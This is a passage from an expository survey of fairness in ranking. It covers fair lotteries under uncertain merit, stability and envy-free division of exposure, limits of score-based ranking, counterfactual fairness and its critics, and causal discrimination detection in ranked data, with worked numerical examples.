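SenSTIR is available in inFairness, IBM's open-source library for individual fairness. According to IBM's *Releases* page, version 0.2.3 added SenSTIR and a tool for auditing rankers. The *inFairness* page on piwheels dates that version to April 2023 and lists no later version. Users must supply the metric and, according to IBM's *SenSR* documentation, ρ, ε, and the number and size of the steps in the search for the worst set.

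Because the search follows gradients, the scoring model has to be smooth, which rules out decision trees. *Individually Fair Gradient Boosting*, by Vargo, Zhang and colleagues, removes this restriction for a related method that trains boosted trees, a popular choice for tabular data. Using their approach for SenSTIR would also require a way to search over whole sets of candidates.

The most recent progress has been on the metric. Olson and colleagues used SenSeI, from the inFairness library, to train classifiers under their estimated metric. SenSTIR accepts metrics of the same mathematical form, so one could train a ranker with a metric based on people's judgements of who is similar to whom, instead of one based on a regression that predicts age or sex. However, a ranker with a smaller ε would need a more accurate metric, because the error in the certificate grows as η/ε.

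## Randomised rankings: uncertain merit and envy

The methods so far either need a similarity metric or assume that relevance scores are accurate. Two lines of work on randomised rankings need no metric. One is based on the probability that each candidate is better than the others, and the other on whether any candidate would gain by trading places with someone else. Both define fairness for the lottery over orderings, not for the single ordering drawn from it, and this is the main objection to them.

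### Merit known only as a probability

Suppose two applicants have grade averages of 3.9 and 3.8. Under the Lipschitz condition, they deserve similar treatment if the metric puts them close together. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, by Singh, Kempe and Joachims, gives a different reason for treating them similarly. Grades are noisy evidence of how well someone will do a job, so there is a good chance that the applicant with 3.8 is better. Always ranking that applicant second is unfair because it ignores this chance.

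The ranker therefore starts from a probability distribution over everyone's merits, which it infers from evidence such as grades or reviews. A lottery is φ-fair if, for every candidate x and every k,

Pr(the lottery puts x in the top k) ≥ φ × Pr(x is one of the k best)

The number φ runs from 0, which allows any ranking, to 1, which is full fairness. Suppose A is better than B with probability 0.6. If φ is 1, A must come first at least 60 per cent of the time and B at least 40 per cent, so both percentages are fixed. If φ is 0.5, the minimums fall to 30 and 20 per cent, so an employer who prefers A can put A first up to 80 per cent of the time. An employer who always puts A first satisfies the condition only if φ is 0.

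The fair lottery depends only on the order of merits, not on the size of the differences. If an employer knew for certain that A's merit was 0.80 and B's was 0.79, the fair lottery would always put A first, whereas the Lipschitz condition would require nearly even chances. Whether it is fair to sort the six job seekers by relevance therefore depends on what relevance means. If relevance is merit itself, known exactly, the sorted list is perfectly fair, despite its steep drops in exposure. But a relevance of 0.80 could mean an 80 per cent chance that this particular employer would find the applicant suitable. If those chances are independent and ties are settled at random, the fair lottery gives exposures from 0.558 down to 0.544, an even narrower range than the 0.567 to 0.535 that the Lipschitz condition produced.

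The framework thus moves the hard moral question from the metric to the distribution. If the distribution underrates a group, a lottery that follows it will be unfair to that group. Singh, Kempe and Joachims accept this but think it is better to argue about the distribution. If an admissions officer believes that tutoring inflates rich applicants' test scores, they would rather the officer state how likely each level of ability is, given an applicant's score and wealth, than simply subtract some points. Other people can then challenge the assumption. This approach is most convincing when merit can eventually be observed, as with sales or job performance, because one can then check the distribution against results.

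Ignoring the size of differences in merit also has a drawback. Suppose one research proposal is certain to have a merit of 1, and another has a 1 per cent chance of a merit of 1,000 and is otherwise worthless. The second has ten times the expected merit, but a fair lottery can fund it only 1 per cent of the time. The paper's answer is that a funder who wants to support such proposals should change its definition of merit, for example to the probability of producing work with more than 100,000 citations.

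### Computing the fair lottery

A perfectly fair lottery is easy to run with Thompson sampling, which draws a merit for each candidate from the distribution and sorts the candidates by the drawn merits. Each candidate's probability of getting a position then equals their probability of deserving it. Every perfectly fair lottery has the same table of position probabilities, because the candidates' chances of reaching the top k add up to k, and so do their chances of belonging there. Nobody can therefore get more than the required minimum, which is their chance of belonging in the top k, without someone else getting less than theirs.

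For values of φ between 0 and 1, the simplest method is to toss a weighted coin to choose between the fair lottery and the sorted list. A linear program that adds the fairness condition to the usual table often does better. Suppose candidate A has a merit of 1, B and C each have a merit of 1 or 0 with equal chance, and an employer interviews the top two. The employer gets the highest expected total merit, 1.5, by always interviewing A and either B or C. If fair coins decide who joins A and which of the two comes first, this lottery is φ-fair for φ = 6/7. Mixing the fair lottery with the sorted list to guarantee the same φ would lower the expected total to about 1.46.

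The authors tested the perfectly fair lottery on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. They treated a film's average rating as its merit and created uncertainty by using only a tenth of the ratings. The lottery lowered NDCG by less than one percentage point, and by at most 2 per cent under the most extreme settings they tried, perhaps partly because average ratings vary so little that even a poor ranking has a high NDCG.

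They also built a paper recommender for KDD 2020, an online computer science conference. It showed 213 attendees papers in order of estimated relevance and showed 248 others rankings drawn by a fair lottery. The lottery roughly halved the number of papers in the lowest tier of exposure and reduced the Gini index of exposure from 0.33 to 0.30. Attendees in both groups looked at about 10.8 pages, with five papers per page. Those with the lottery read fewer abstracts, 2.7 on average against 3.7, but none of the differences in behaviour was statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to rule out that the lottery made the recommender less useful. The researchers also chose the amount of uncertainty themselves, reasoning that every accepted paper must be highly relevant to somebody. The experiment therefore shows that a lottery spreads exposure among papers, but not that each paper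 got the exposure it deserved.

A fair lottery also makes the employer bear the consequences of its own ignorance. Suppose a hiring site knows which majority candidate is best, with a merit of 1. One of ten minority candidates is very slightly better and the other nine are unsuitable, but the site cannot tell which is which. If it maximises expected merit, it recommends the majority candidate and loses almost nothing by ignoring the minority. Under a fair lottery, it has to recommend each minority candidate a tenth of the time, and expected merit falls to about 0.1. This gives the site a strong reason to learn more about minority candidates, though few employers would accept such a loss in the meantime. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) treats the same problem between groups and proposes a ranking that spreads the losses from uncertainty evenly across them. Devic, Kempe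 and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in Matching under Uncertainty*, extend uncertain merit to two-sided markets, such as assigning students to schools.

### Stability as a Lipschitz condition

Predictions of merit usually come from a trained model, and training the same model twice gives slightly different predictions. Devic, Korolova and colleagues (2024), in *Stability and Multigroup Fairness in Ranking with Uncertain Predictions*, require that such small changes have small effects. In their setting, a model gives each candidate a probability of belonging to each of several classes, such as irrelevant, suitable and extremely relevant. A ranking method turns this table of predictions, P, into a table of position probabilities, r(P). The method is γ-stable if, for any two tables of predictions P and P′,

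largest difference between matching entries of r(P) and r(P′) ≤ γ × sum of the differences between P and P′

This is a Lipschitz condition like that of Dwork and colleagues, but it compares two tables of predictions instead of two people. Suppose A and B have similar predictions, and we swap those predictions. If the method doesn't use names, A and B must also swap their chances of each position. But the swap barely changes the table, so a stable method can barely change anyone's chances. This means A's and B's chances were close to begin with. An individually fair classifier followed by a stable, name-blind method therefore gives similar people similar chances of each position, which sorting does not guarantee.

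The guarantee covers each position separately, so small differences could add up over a long list. The fair lottery gives a stronger guarantee if it draws each candidate's class independently, because the earlier limit for independently drawn scores then applies to the whole distribution over positions.

A method that gives one fixed order for each table of predictions cannot be stable unless it ignores the predictions. If one table is gradually changed into another that leads to a different order, the order has to jump at some point, and there a tiny change in the predictions moves somebody's chance of a position from 0 to 1. *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (2025) seeks stability without a lottery by letting the output be a set. Devic and colleagues proved that the fair lottery is 1-stable. If A has a 51 per cent chance of being suitable and B has a 50 per cent chance, the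 lottery puts A first 50.5 per cent of the time. If retraining swaps the two predictions, A's chance of coming first drops to 49.5 per cent, whereas a sorted list would reverse.

To see how much this matters in practice, they trained 15 pairs of neural networks to predict whether Californians had jobs. The networks in each pair started from the same weights and differed only in the randomness of training. They then used both networks to rank random sets of 30 people. Under the fair lottery, the largest change in anyone's chance of any position from one network to the other averaged 0.011. Under sorting, it averaged 0.947, so at least one person changed position in nearly every comparison.

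This stability reduced ranking quality more than fairness had on MovieLens. On a scale from 0 for the worst possible order to 1 for the best, the fair lottery scored about 0.73 and a random order about 0.55. The lottery therefore kept only about 40 per cent of sorting's advantage over a random order. On data about students at risk of dropping out, it kept about two thirds. A designer can again mix the lottery with the sorted list, but the mixture is only approximately stable.

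Devic and colleagues also proved a guarantee for groups. If the model's predictions are right on average within each of many overlapping groups, such as women aged 45 to 65, the fair lottery gives each group nearly the same chances of each position as it would using the true probabilities. Smaller groups bring this closer to a guarantee for individuals. However, the permitted error in these chances is the number of classes times the number of candidates times the average prediction error, weighted by the group's share of the population. With three classes and 30 candidates, the guarantee is empty unless this weighted error is below about 0.0004.

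### Positions as goods to divide

Fairness based on uncertain merit still ties a candidate's position to merit. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, instead treat positions as goods to divide among candidates. They object that nobody has justified making exposure proportional to relevance rather than to, say, its square. Exposure also does little for candidates if the wrong people see them. A hiring site could give men and women equal exposure while showing men mainly for well-paid jobs and women mainly for badly paid ones.

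They therefore measure a candidate's impact. For each user of the site, such as an employer, they multiply the candidate's exposure to that user by the candidate's relevance to that user, then add up the results. This is roughly the number of interested users who see the candidate. They take two requirements from the economics of fair division:

- Envy-freeness: no candidate would have more impact with another candidate's positions than with their own.
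- Dominance over the uniform lottery: every candidate has at least as much impact as under a random order, and somebody has more.

Their example has two employers and two candidates, and only the top position gets attention. Candidate 1 has a relevance of 0.8 to the first employer and 0.5 to the second. Candidate 2's relevance is 0.3 to the first and 0.4 to the second.

| Rule | First employer's top position | Second employer's top position | Impact of 1 | Impact of 2 | Total |
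|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Candidate 1 | Candidate 1 | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Merit-proportional exposure | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2, 70% of the time | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.23 |
| Nash welfare | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Uniform lottery | Either, 50% each | Either, 50% each | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The candidates' relevances add up to 1.3 and 0.7, so merit-proportional exposure gives Candidate 2 a total exposure of 0.7 out of 2. Employers as a group do best if all of this exposure comes from the second employer, which gives Candidate 2 an impact of 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. A random order would have given 0.35, so the rule fails the dominance requirement. It also fails envy-freeness, because Candidate 1 has all of the first employer's top position and 30 per cent of the second's, which would be worth 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.42 to Candidate 2, more than the 0.28 it receives.

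The Nash welfare rule chooses the lottery with the highest product of everyone's impacts. Shifting exposure from one candidate to another increases the product only if the percentage gain is larger than the percentage loss. In the example, giving Candidate 1 a tenth of the second employer's top position would raise Candidate 1's impact by about 6 per cent but lower Candidate 2's by 10 per cent, so the rule leaves that position with Candidate 2. No candidate can end up with zero impact, because the product would then be zero. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which makes the problem convex and therefore practical to solve.

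Saito and Joachims proved that when only the top position counts, the Nash lottery is free of envy and leaves nobody worse off than a random order would. With more positions, both properties hold approximately if every candidate has enough close substitutes. In either case, nobody's impact can rise unless someone else's falls.

The rule ignores the overall scale of a candidate's relevances. If they all fall by 10 per cent, the product falls by 10 per cent for every lottery, so the best lottery stays the same. If guests' prejudice lowers all of a host's ratings by the same proportion, the host therefore keeps the same positions, whereas equity of attention would give that host less attention. But a candidate who is twice as relevant to everybody also gets nothing extra. If there is only one employer, envy-freeness means equal exposure, even between Singh and Joachims's applicants with relevances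 of 0.82 and 0.01. The approach makes most sense in markets where users want different things.

The same issue affects their general result against merit-proportional exposure. They construct markets in which one item does worse and worse relative to a random order as the market grows. With 100 users and 100 items, the item's impact is at most 4 per cent of what a random order would give. But every user finds this item only a hundredth as relevant as the best one, and many people would think it fair for such an item to do badly.

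In simulations with 100 users, 50 items and five positions that counted, Saito and Joachims varied how unequally popular the items were. At the most unequal setting, 80 per cent of items had an impact more than 10 per cent lower under sorting than under a random order, compared with 40 per cent under merit-proportional exposure. No item lost that much under the Nash rule, which also produced almost no envy, but its total impact fell as popularity became more unequal. A variant that gives more relevant items more weight in the product produced over 40 per cent less envy than merit-proportional exposure, with a total impact at most about 4 per cent lower. On Delicious, a real data set in which labelled records stood in for users and their labels for items, this variant had a slightly higher total impact than merit-proportional exposure but more envy.

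### Before and after the draw

A common objection to all these lotteries is that they are fair only before the draw, which is little comfort to an applicant who loses. Singh, Kempe and Joachims agree that this feels worse in hiring than on a shopping site, where luck evens out over many rankings. They also note that statistical tests can show whether a site that ranks the same products thousands of times uses a fair lottery, but nobody can tell from one hiring decision whether the employer chose at random.

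Their main reply is that a fixed rule leaves someone equally disappointed. If an employer picks an applicant with a grade average of 3.91 over one with 3.90, the choice is also close to random, whereas a coin toss would at least give both applicants a chance. The employer can point to a rule, but they suspect that many employers want decisions they can defend more than decisions that are fair.

When the candidates are not equally likely to be the best, though, the lottery makes more mistakes than sorting. In the earlier example, A is better than B with probability 0.6. Always putting A first puts the worse candidate on top 40 per cent of the time, while the fair lottery does so 48 per cent of the time. In return, when B is the better candidate, B comes first in 40 per cent of draws instead of never. This benefit matters most when many employers use the same ranker, because separate lotteries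 would put B first for some of them, instead of second everywhere.

### The limits of sorting by scores

In *Scoring Is Not Enough*, Singh (not the Singh of Singh and Joachims), Kash and Ohannessian (2026) measure fairness after the draw, and they compare two groups rather than individuals. For each ordering, they multiply each candidate's relevance by the weight of the candidate's position, average the results within each group, and take the absolute difference between the two averages. They then average these differences over the lottery. Singh and Joachims average over the lottery first, so a draw that favours men can cancel out one that favours women.

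The measured gap in exposure depends heavily on whether one averages over draws before or after computing it. The fair coin for the six job seekers gives men and women the same expected exposure, but in every draw one sex has an average exposure 0.16 higher than the other. If one computes the gap in each draw and then averages, no lottery can beat the best single ordering, because an average of gaps cannot be lower than the smallest gap. For the six job seekers, the smallest possible gap is 0.06. One way to reach it is to put one man first and the other two last, which disadvantages those two men.

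Rankings are usually made by giving each candidate a score and sorting. The paper's main result is that, if fairness gets any weight, there are cases in which no scoring function achieves the best trade-off between fairness and usefulness to the reader, even if it uses each candidate's exact relevance and group. Suppose one man and two women are equally relevant. A score that depends only on relevance and sex has to put the man first or last. His exposure is 0.43 above the women's average if he is first and 0.32 below it if he is last. Putting him second reduces the gap to 0.12. In a list with two men and one woman, the woman should be second. No fixed score can do both, because the right place for a candidate depends on who else is in the list.

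Adding independent random noise to each score does not remove the problem. The result therefore covers the type of lottery that Bower and colleagues use in SenSTIR and the fair lottery of Devic and colleagues, which draws each candidate's class independently and then sorts. It does not cover methods that compute the whole list jointly, such as linear programs.

Singh and colleagues measured the shortfall on synthetic lists of eight items, small enough to check every possible order. The best fixed score and a trained SenSTIR-type lottery performed about equally, and both fell well short of the best orders. Beam search came close to the best orders. It builds a list from the top down and keeps only the most promising partial lists at each step, four in this experiment.

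They also ranked criminal defendants from the COMPAS data set by a risk score for violence, with black and white defendants as the two groups. Beam search gave equal or better trade-offs for most settings, but sorting may not explain the whole difference, because beam search used relevance predictions from boosted trees while the scoring method used a simpler linear model.

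## Kusner and colleagues: the same decision had the person's group been different

In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) base their criterion on an account of how a person's sex or race affects the data about them, which none of the methods so far uses. A prediction about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group, taking into account all the consequences of that change.

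### Causal models and counterfactuals

A causal model contains observed variables, such as a student's race, sex and grades, and background variables, which no observed variable influences and which are usually unmeasured. Each observed variable has an equation that computes its value from its direct causes. The model can be drawn as a graph with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no loops. A variable's descendants are all the variables reachable from it by following the arrows.

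To work out the effect of changing a variable, one replaces its equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. Setting a variable to a value is different from observing that value. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which how long a sprinkler runs depends on the season. Finding the sprinkler on is therefore evidence about the season and the chance of rain, but switching it on by hand is not.

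A counterfactual concerns a particular person, about whom one already knows something. Computing it takes three steps:

1. Infer the person's background variables from the observed facts.
2. Set the protected attribute to another value.
3. Recompute the attribute's descendants, keeping the background variables as inferred.

Write A for the protected attribute, X for the other observed facts, and Ŷ(a) for the prediction the person would get with the attribute set to a. The predictor is counterfactually fair if

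P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y, every combination of facts x and a, and every other possible value a′. Both sides describe the same person, whose actual attribute is a. The left side gives the chances of each prediction as things are, and the right side gives them after the three steps.

The criterion compares probabilities because the facts may not determine the background variables and the predictor may be random. A stricter version would require the predictions in the actual and counterfactual worlds to match with certainty. Kusner and colleagues decided against it, partly because they doubted that separate random draws in the two worlds would be unfair.

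### The red car

In their best-known example, an insurer wants to predict drivers' accident costs. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else.

As a made-up example, let A be 1 for the half of drivers who belong to that race and 0 for the others. Aggressiveness, U, has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both groups. A car's redness score is X = 2A + U, and a driver's expected cost is 100U dollars above the average.

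For a driver with A = 1 and X = 2, the first step gives U = 2 − 2 = 0, which means average aggressiveness. The second step sets A to 0, and the third gives a new redness score of 0. If an insurer leaves race out of its data, the best linear prediction of extra cost is 50(X − 1). With race included, the best prediction is 100X − 200A.

| Pricing rule | Driver as they are | Same driver in the other group |
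|---|---|---|
| Colour only | $50 above average | $50 below average |
| Colour and race | Average | Average |

Leaving race out makes the price unfair, although accident costs do not depend on race. Including race lets the insurer subtract the part of the colour preference that comes from race, leaving only the part that comes from aggressiveness. Kusner and colleagues proved that the same is true of any linear model with this structure.

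Including the protected attribute does not always make a predictor counterfactually fair. Suppose a university predicts success after graduation from students' grades and sex. Talent raises both grades and success, while discrimination lowers both for women. A regression on grades and sex will adjust for the effect of discrimination on grades, but its predictions will also include the effect of discrimination on success. It will therefore predict less success for a woman than it would have if she had been a man.

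### Building a predictor that passes

A simple lemma gives a general solution. Any predictor that uses only variables the attribute does not influence, directly or indirectly, is counterfactually fair. Changing the attribute leaves these inputs as they were, so the prediction stays the same. Background variables always qualify. (The lemma gives a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. The insurer's second rule uses both race and colour, but their effects cancel out.)

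The learning algorithm, FairLearning, follows from the lemma. It needs a causal model and data on past cases:

1. For each person, draw several plausible values of the background variables, given the person's attribute and other facts.
2. Make one copy of the person's record for each draw, and add the drawn values to it.
3. Train a predictor of the outcome on the drawn values and on any observed variables that the attribute does not influence.

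For a new person, the algorithm draws background values in the same way and averages the resulting predictions.

Kusner and colleagues tested the approach on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict a student's first-year average from race, sex, entrance exam score and earlier grades. They believed that race and sex had influenced both the exam scores and the grades, so no observed variable was safe to use. They therefore built two predictors on stronger assumptions:

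- Fair K assumes that an unmeasured variable, knowledge, affects exam scores, grades and first-year averages, and does not depend on race or sex. It infers each student's knowledge and uses nothing else.
- Fair Add predicts each student's exam score and grades from race and sex, then uses only the differences between the actual and predicted values.

| Predictor | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Exam score, grades, race, sex | 0.873 |
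| Unaware | Exam score, grades | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | Differences from predicted exam score and grades | 0.918 |
| Fair K | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The errors are root mean squared errors on the 20 per cent of students held out for testing. The two fair predictors had errors about 5 and 6 per cent higher than the full predictor. Part of this increase may not be a real loss of accuracy, because Kusner and colleagues thought the first-year averages were biased too.

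They then took Fair K's causal model as true and simulated the same students with a different race or sex. Changing race shifted the full predictor's results, and the unaware predictor's somewhat less. Changing sex made little difference to either, because sex had hardly any influence on grades or exam scores in the fitted model. Fair K passes this test by construction. The experiment therefore shows how much accuracy is lost by requiring counterfactual fairness if the causal model is right, but it gives no evidence that it is.

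### Effects that are real, or acceptable

The criterion removes the attribute's influence even where the attribute affects real outcomes. Suppose customers avoid businesses whose owners belong to an ethnic minority, so these owners default on loans more often. A counterfactually fair prediction has to ignore this added risk, although it is real and a default also hurts the borrower. Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, takes this criticism seriously in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), but replies that such an owner is more likely to fail, not certain to. A lender could use an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases, and public funds or tax incentives could cover some of the losses.

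Other effects of an attribute may be acceptable grounds for a decision. In the 1970s, the University of California at Berkeley admitted 44 per cent of the men who applied to its graduate school and 35 per cent of the women. The gap arose because more women applied to departments that were harder to get into, and it vanished within departments. If sex influences the choice of department, that choice is an unfair basis for admission under the basic criterion. Kusner and colleagues therefore also define a path-specific version, which blocks only the routes of influence that the analyst judges unfair. For Berkeley, the analyst would have to judge whether the women chose departments freely enough for their choices to be acceptable grounds for admission. Ranking researchers call a variable on an accepted route a resolving variable.

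### One person in two worlds

Dwork and colleagues compare two people, while counterfactual fairness compares one person with a counterfactual version of themselves, so the two criteria can conflict. In the insurance example, a driver with A = 1 and U = 0 and another with A = 0 and U = 2 both have a redness score of 2. The fair rule charges the first driver the average price and the second $200 more. This would break the Lipschitz condition if the similarity metric were the difference in redness. If the metric were the difference in aggressiveness, both criteria would allow different prices. Kusner and colleagues point out that one can define individual fairness this way, by treating people with the same background variables equally. A causal model can therefore help define the metric that Dwork and colleagues left open.

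But like SenSTIR, the criterion doesn't limit how much a small relevant difference can affect the outcome. A rule that adds $1,000 to the price only when aggressiveness is above 1 is counterfactually fair.

The criterion also covers only one person's prediction at a time. Silva recommends predicting something about each applicant separately, such as their first-year average, and then allocating places by a fixed rule. Silva writes that anyone who expects counterfactual fairness to settle ranking constraints by itself has "seriously misunderstood it". But if each score depends only on that person's background variables, changing one candidate's group leaves every score, and therefore the sorted order, unchanged.

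### A model nobody can fully test

Suppose half of all men and half of all women pass a test. In one causal model, sex makes no difference to anyone's result. In another, half of all people would pass only if they were men, and the other half only if they were women. Both models fit the data, and randomly assigning sex, if that were possible, would not distinguish them. An employer who hires everyone who passes and no one else is counterfactually fair under the first model, but under the second, every decision would have been reversed had the applicant's sex been different.

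Kusner and colleagues concede that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations and experiments, so they call the untestable part of any model a conjecture. A simpler criterion would compare only the average prediction if everyone were a man with the average if everyone were a woman. This needs weaker assumptions, but the employer passes it under both models. Anyone who relies on the comparison of averages because the second model seems far-fetched is also making an unstated counterfactual assumption.

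Kusner and colleagues later reduced the dependence on a single model by requiring approximate fairness under several competing models at once. Silva favours calculating the range of answers that the data allow. Either way, a predictor is counterfactually fair only relative to the models considered. Publishing the model at least lets others challenge it, as Dwork and colleagues wanted for the similarity metric.

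### Changing race or sex

The second step of the calculation changes a person's race or sex while their background stays the same. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, object that this requires saying what race is. They consider the claim that an applicant, Nora, would not have been denied admission had she not been Latina. If race were a biological trait, one could perhaps imagine switching it, but they regard that view as scientifically outdated. If races do not exist, there is nothing to switch. If race is a product of history and power, they doubt that one can vary it separately from them. They conclude that counterfactual fairness may need the outdated biological view.

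Kasirzadeh and Smart describe the criterion as changing Nora's race while everything else about her stays the same. Kusner and colleagues hold fixed only what race does not influence, so part of the criticism does not apply to their criterion. But Kasirzadeh and Smart also ask how anyone knows what race does not influence, and that question does apply.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social category. They compare this to how belief in the pope's infallibility is arguably part of what makes Catholicism what it is, rather than a cause or effect of it. If every Catholic replaced Sunday Mass with a Saturday service at a synagogue, being Catholic would mean something else, yet a causal model would treat the category as unchanged. Similarly, they argue that the association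 of mathematics with men is part of what being a man or a woman means. A model therefore cannot change which departments women apply to and assume that sex's other effects would stay the same.

They add that discrimination is a distinctive wrong because of these social meanings. Rejecting people for having attached earlobes would be irrational, but it would not be discrimination in the same sense, because earlobes have no social meaning. They propose using diagrams of what makes up a category alongside a moral theory of which treatment is wrong.

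This objection is strongest against the path-specific version, which has to separate one effect of sex from another. The basic version lets all the effects change together, but it still has to separate sex and its effects from a background variable such as knowledge. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument casts doubt on that separation too.

Kusner and colleagues reply that "race" in a causal model is shorthand for many narrower changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. For instance, experiments that randomise the names on job applications change how employers perceive an applicant's race. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that there is no agreed account of perceived race either.

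*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) offers a more developed reply. Suppose a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Redness causes the pecking, even though nobody can change an object from red to blue without also changing its exact shade, perhaps from crimson to cyan. Mossé and colleagues treat race in the same way, as a summary of more detailed features such as ancestry, appearance, name and education. These features go in a separate, lower-level model, and changing a person's race means changing some of them. Race can then be a cause even if it is socially constructed.

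The reply works only if different ways of changing race have roughly the same effect. As Mossé and colleagues note, changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé may have a different effect from changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically black university. Choosing which features to change is also partly a moral decision, which the abstraction makes explicit but doesn't resolve. In 2020, the US Supreme Court considered the case of a man whose employer had fired him for being gay. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, who would have kept her job, while the dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, who would also have been fired.

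### Is it demographic parity under another name?

Demographic parity, which Dwork and colleagues called statistical parity, requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that counterfactual fairness is basically equivalent to this criterion. If they are right, counterfactual fairness is itself a group measure, but one that needs a causal model to compute.

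They first argue that counterfactual fairness implies parity. Under a counterfactually fair predictor, women's predictions have the same distribution as they would if all the women were men. If background variables have the same distribution in both sexes, these hypothetical men are statistically the same as the real ones, so the predictions for women and men must have the same distribution. Kusner and colleagues proved a version of this in 2017, and *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves it for the Berkeley example when sex shares no hidden causes with the other variables.

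Silva accepts this argument only as a special case. It fails when a predictor uses something that is correlated with the attribute but not caused by it. A mother's race influences her child's race, not the reverse, so a predictor could use the mother's race and still be counterfactually fair with respect to the child's, even though its predictions could differ greatly between races. Kusner and colleagues would normally expect an analyst to protect the mother's race as well, but Silva stresses that the definition does not require this.

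Rosenblatt and Witter also argue in the other direction. They take any predictor that satisfies parity, call its output a background variable, and use that variable as the prediction. Changing the attribute does not change background variables, so the prediction stays the same. Silva objects that calling the output a background variable does not make it one. The output may come from exam scores, which the attribute can influence.

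Silva's counterexample is a predictor that measures how many standard deviations a person's score lies from the average of their own group. If scores are normally distributed, the predictions have the same distribution in both groups, so parity holds. Suppose a woman scores two standard deviations above the women's average. If the correlation between people's scores as women and as men is 1, her prediction as a man would also be 2. If the correlation is 0.5, her expected prediction as a man would be only 1, and the predictor is not counterfactually fair. No data can reveal this correlation, because nobody takes the test both as a woman and as a man.

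Silva is right about the definition. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that a predictor can satisfy parity and fail counterfactual fairness when the causal model is fixed in advance. Their result depends on choosing the model afterwards, so it is better read as a warning that a company free to choose its own model could certify as counterfactually fair any predictor that satisfies parity.

They also repeated the law-school experiment and compared the predictions for four groups defined by race and sex. Fair K's predictions showed no detectable difference between the groups (p = 0.95), but Fair Add's differed clearly (p = 6 × 10⁻¹⁵). Fair Add is supposed to use only quantities that are independent of race and sex, so this result is evidence against its causal model. Parity is therefore a useful check on the independence assumption, but passing it does not prove counterfactual fairness.

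A much simpler method, which rescales each group's scores to match the distribution of the whole population, had an error of 0.919, compared with 0.936 for Fair K in the same run. It also keeps the original order within each group, whereas the causal methods considerably reordered a sample of 40 black men. Rosenblatt and Witter think a stable order is easier to trust. Silva replies that first-year averages are so noisy that we should expect large changes in order.

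A ranking can depend on the choice of causal model. Suppose employers' prejudice lowers the relevance of each woman among the six job seekers by 0.03. Removing this effect raises the women's relevance to 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, so each ties with one of the men. Breaking the ties at random gives both sexes the same expected exposure, as Singh and Joachims's fair coin does. If instead sex has no effect on relevance and the gap arose by chance in this pool, the sorted list is already counterfactually fair, with the three men in the top three places.

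## Two causal models of ranked data

The list of six job seekers alone cannot show whether sex lowered the women's relevance. Two teams have built causal models of ranked data. The first model estimates how much race or age influenced a finished ranking, while the second uses the candidates' scores to build a new ranking without that influence.

### Turning positions back into scores

*On Discrimination Discovery and Removal in Ranked Data using Causal Graph* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2018) argues that statistical parity can give the wrong answer. In its example, ten job applicants each have marks from 1 to 5 for interview and education, and five belong to a race that the employer may favour.

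| Group | Averages of the two marks | Averages plus a racial bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured race | 3, 3, 2, 1.5, 1 | 5, 5, 4, 3.5, 3 |
| Other race | 5, 4.5, 4, 3.5, 3 | 5, 4.5, 4, 3.5, 3 |

A ranker that sorts applicants by their average marks puts one race in the first four places, so it fails statistical parity. A ranker that adds two points for the other race passes, because the races can then alternate all the way down the list if ties are broken suitably. Yet only the second ranker uses race. The example assumes the marks are fair. If the marks understated the second group's ability by two points, the bonus would correct the error.

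Wu and colleagues want to detect such a bonus from the ranking and the applicants' profiles. Standard causal models treat each person's outcome as a variable of its own, but a person's position depends on everyone else's. They therefore convert positions to scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each candidate i a score s(i) and assumes that

P(i ranks above j) = e^s(i) / (e^s(i) + e^s(j))

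If i's score is 1 higher than j's, for example, i ranks above j with probability 0.73. The estimated scores are the ones that maximize the product of these probabilities over all pairs in the observed order.

They then use a standard algorithm to infer a causal graph from the data, on the assumption that nothing influences the protected attribute and that the score influences nothing else. The graph lets them separate two effects on the disfavoured group:

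- The direct effect is how much higher its members would score on average if the ranker treated them as members of the favoured group and their other attributes stayed the same.
- The indirect effect is how much higher they would score if only certain stand-ins for race, such as postcode, changed to what they would have been in the favoured group.

The analyst chooses the stand-ins. Any effect of race through other attributes, such as education, counts as explained.

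Suppose the average scores are as follows:

| Group | Score in postcode A | Score in postcode B | Share living in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured | 6.0 | 5.0 | 80% |
| Other | 5.5 | 4.5 | 30% |

The direct effect is 0.5, because the favoured group scores 0.5 higher in each postcode. Living in postcode A adds one point, and the other group's share there would rise by 50 percentage points, so the indirect effect is also 0.5. The two effects add up to the one-point gap between the groups' averages, 5.8 and 4.8.

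Wu and colleagues divide each effect by the favoured group's average score and report discrimination if the ratio exceeds 0.05. They take this threshold from the British equality regulator's treatment of the gender pay gap. Here both ratios are 0.086.

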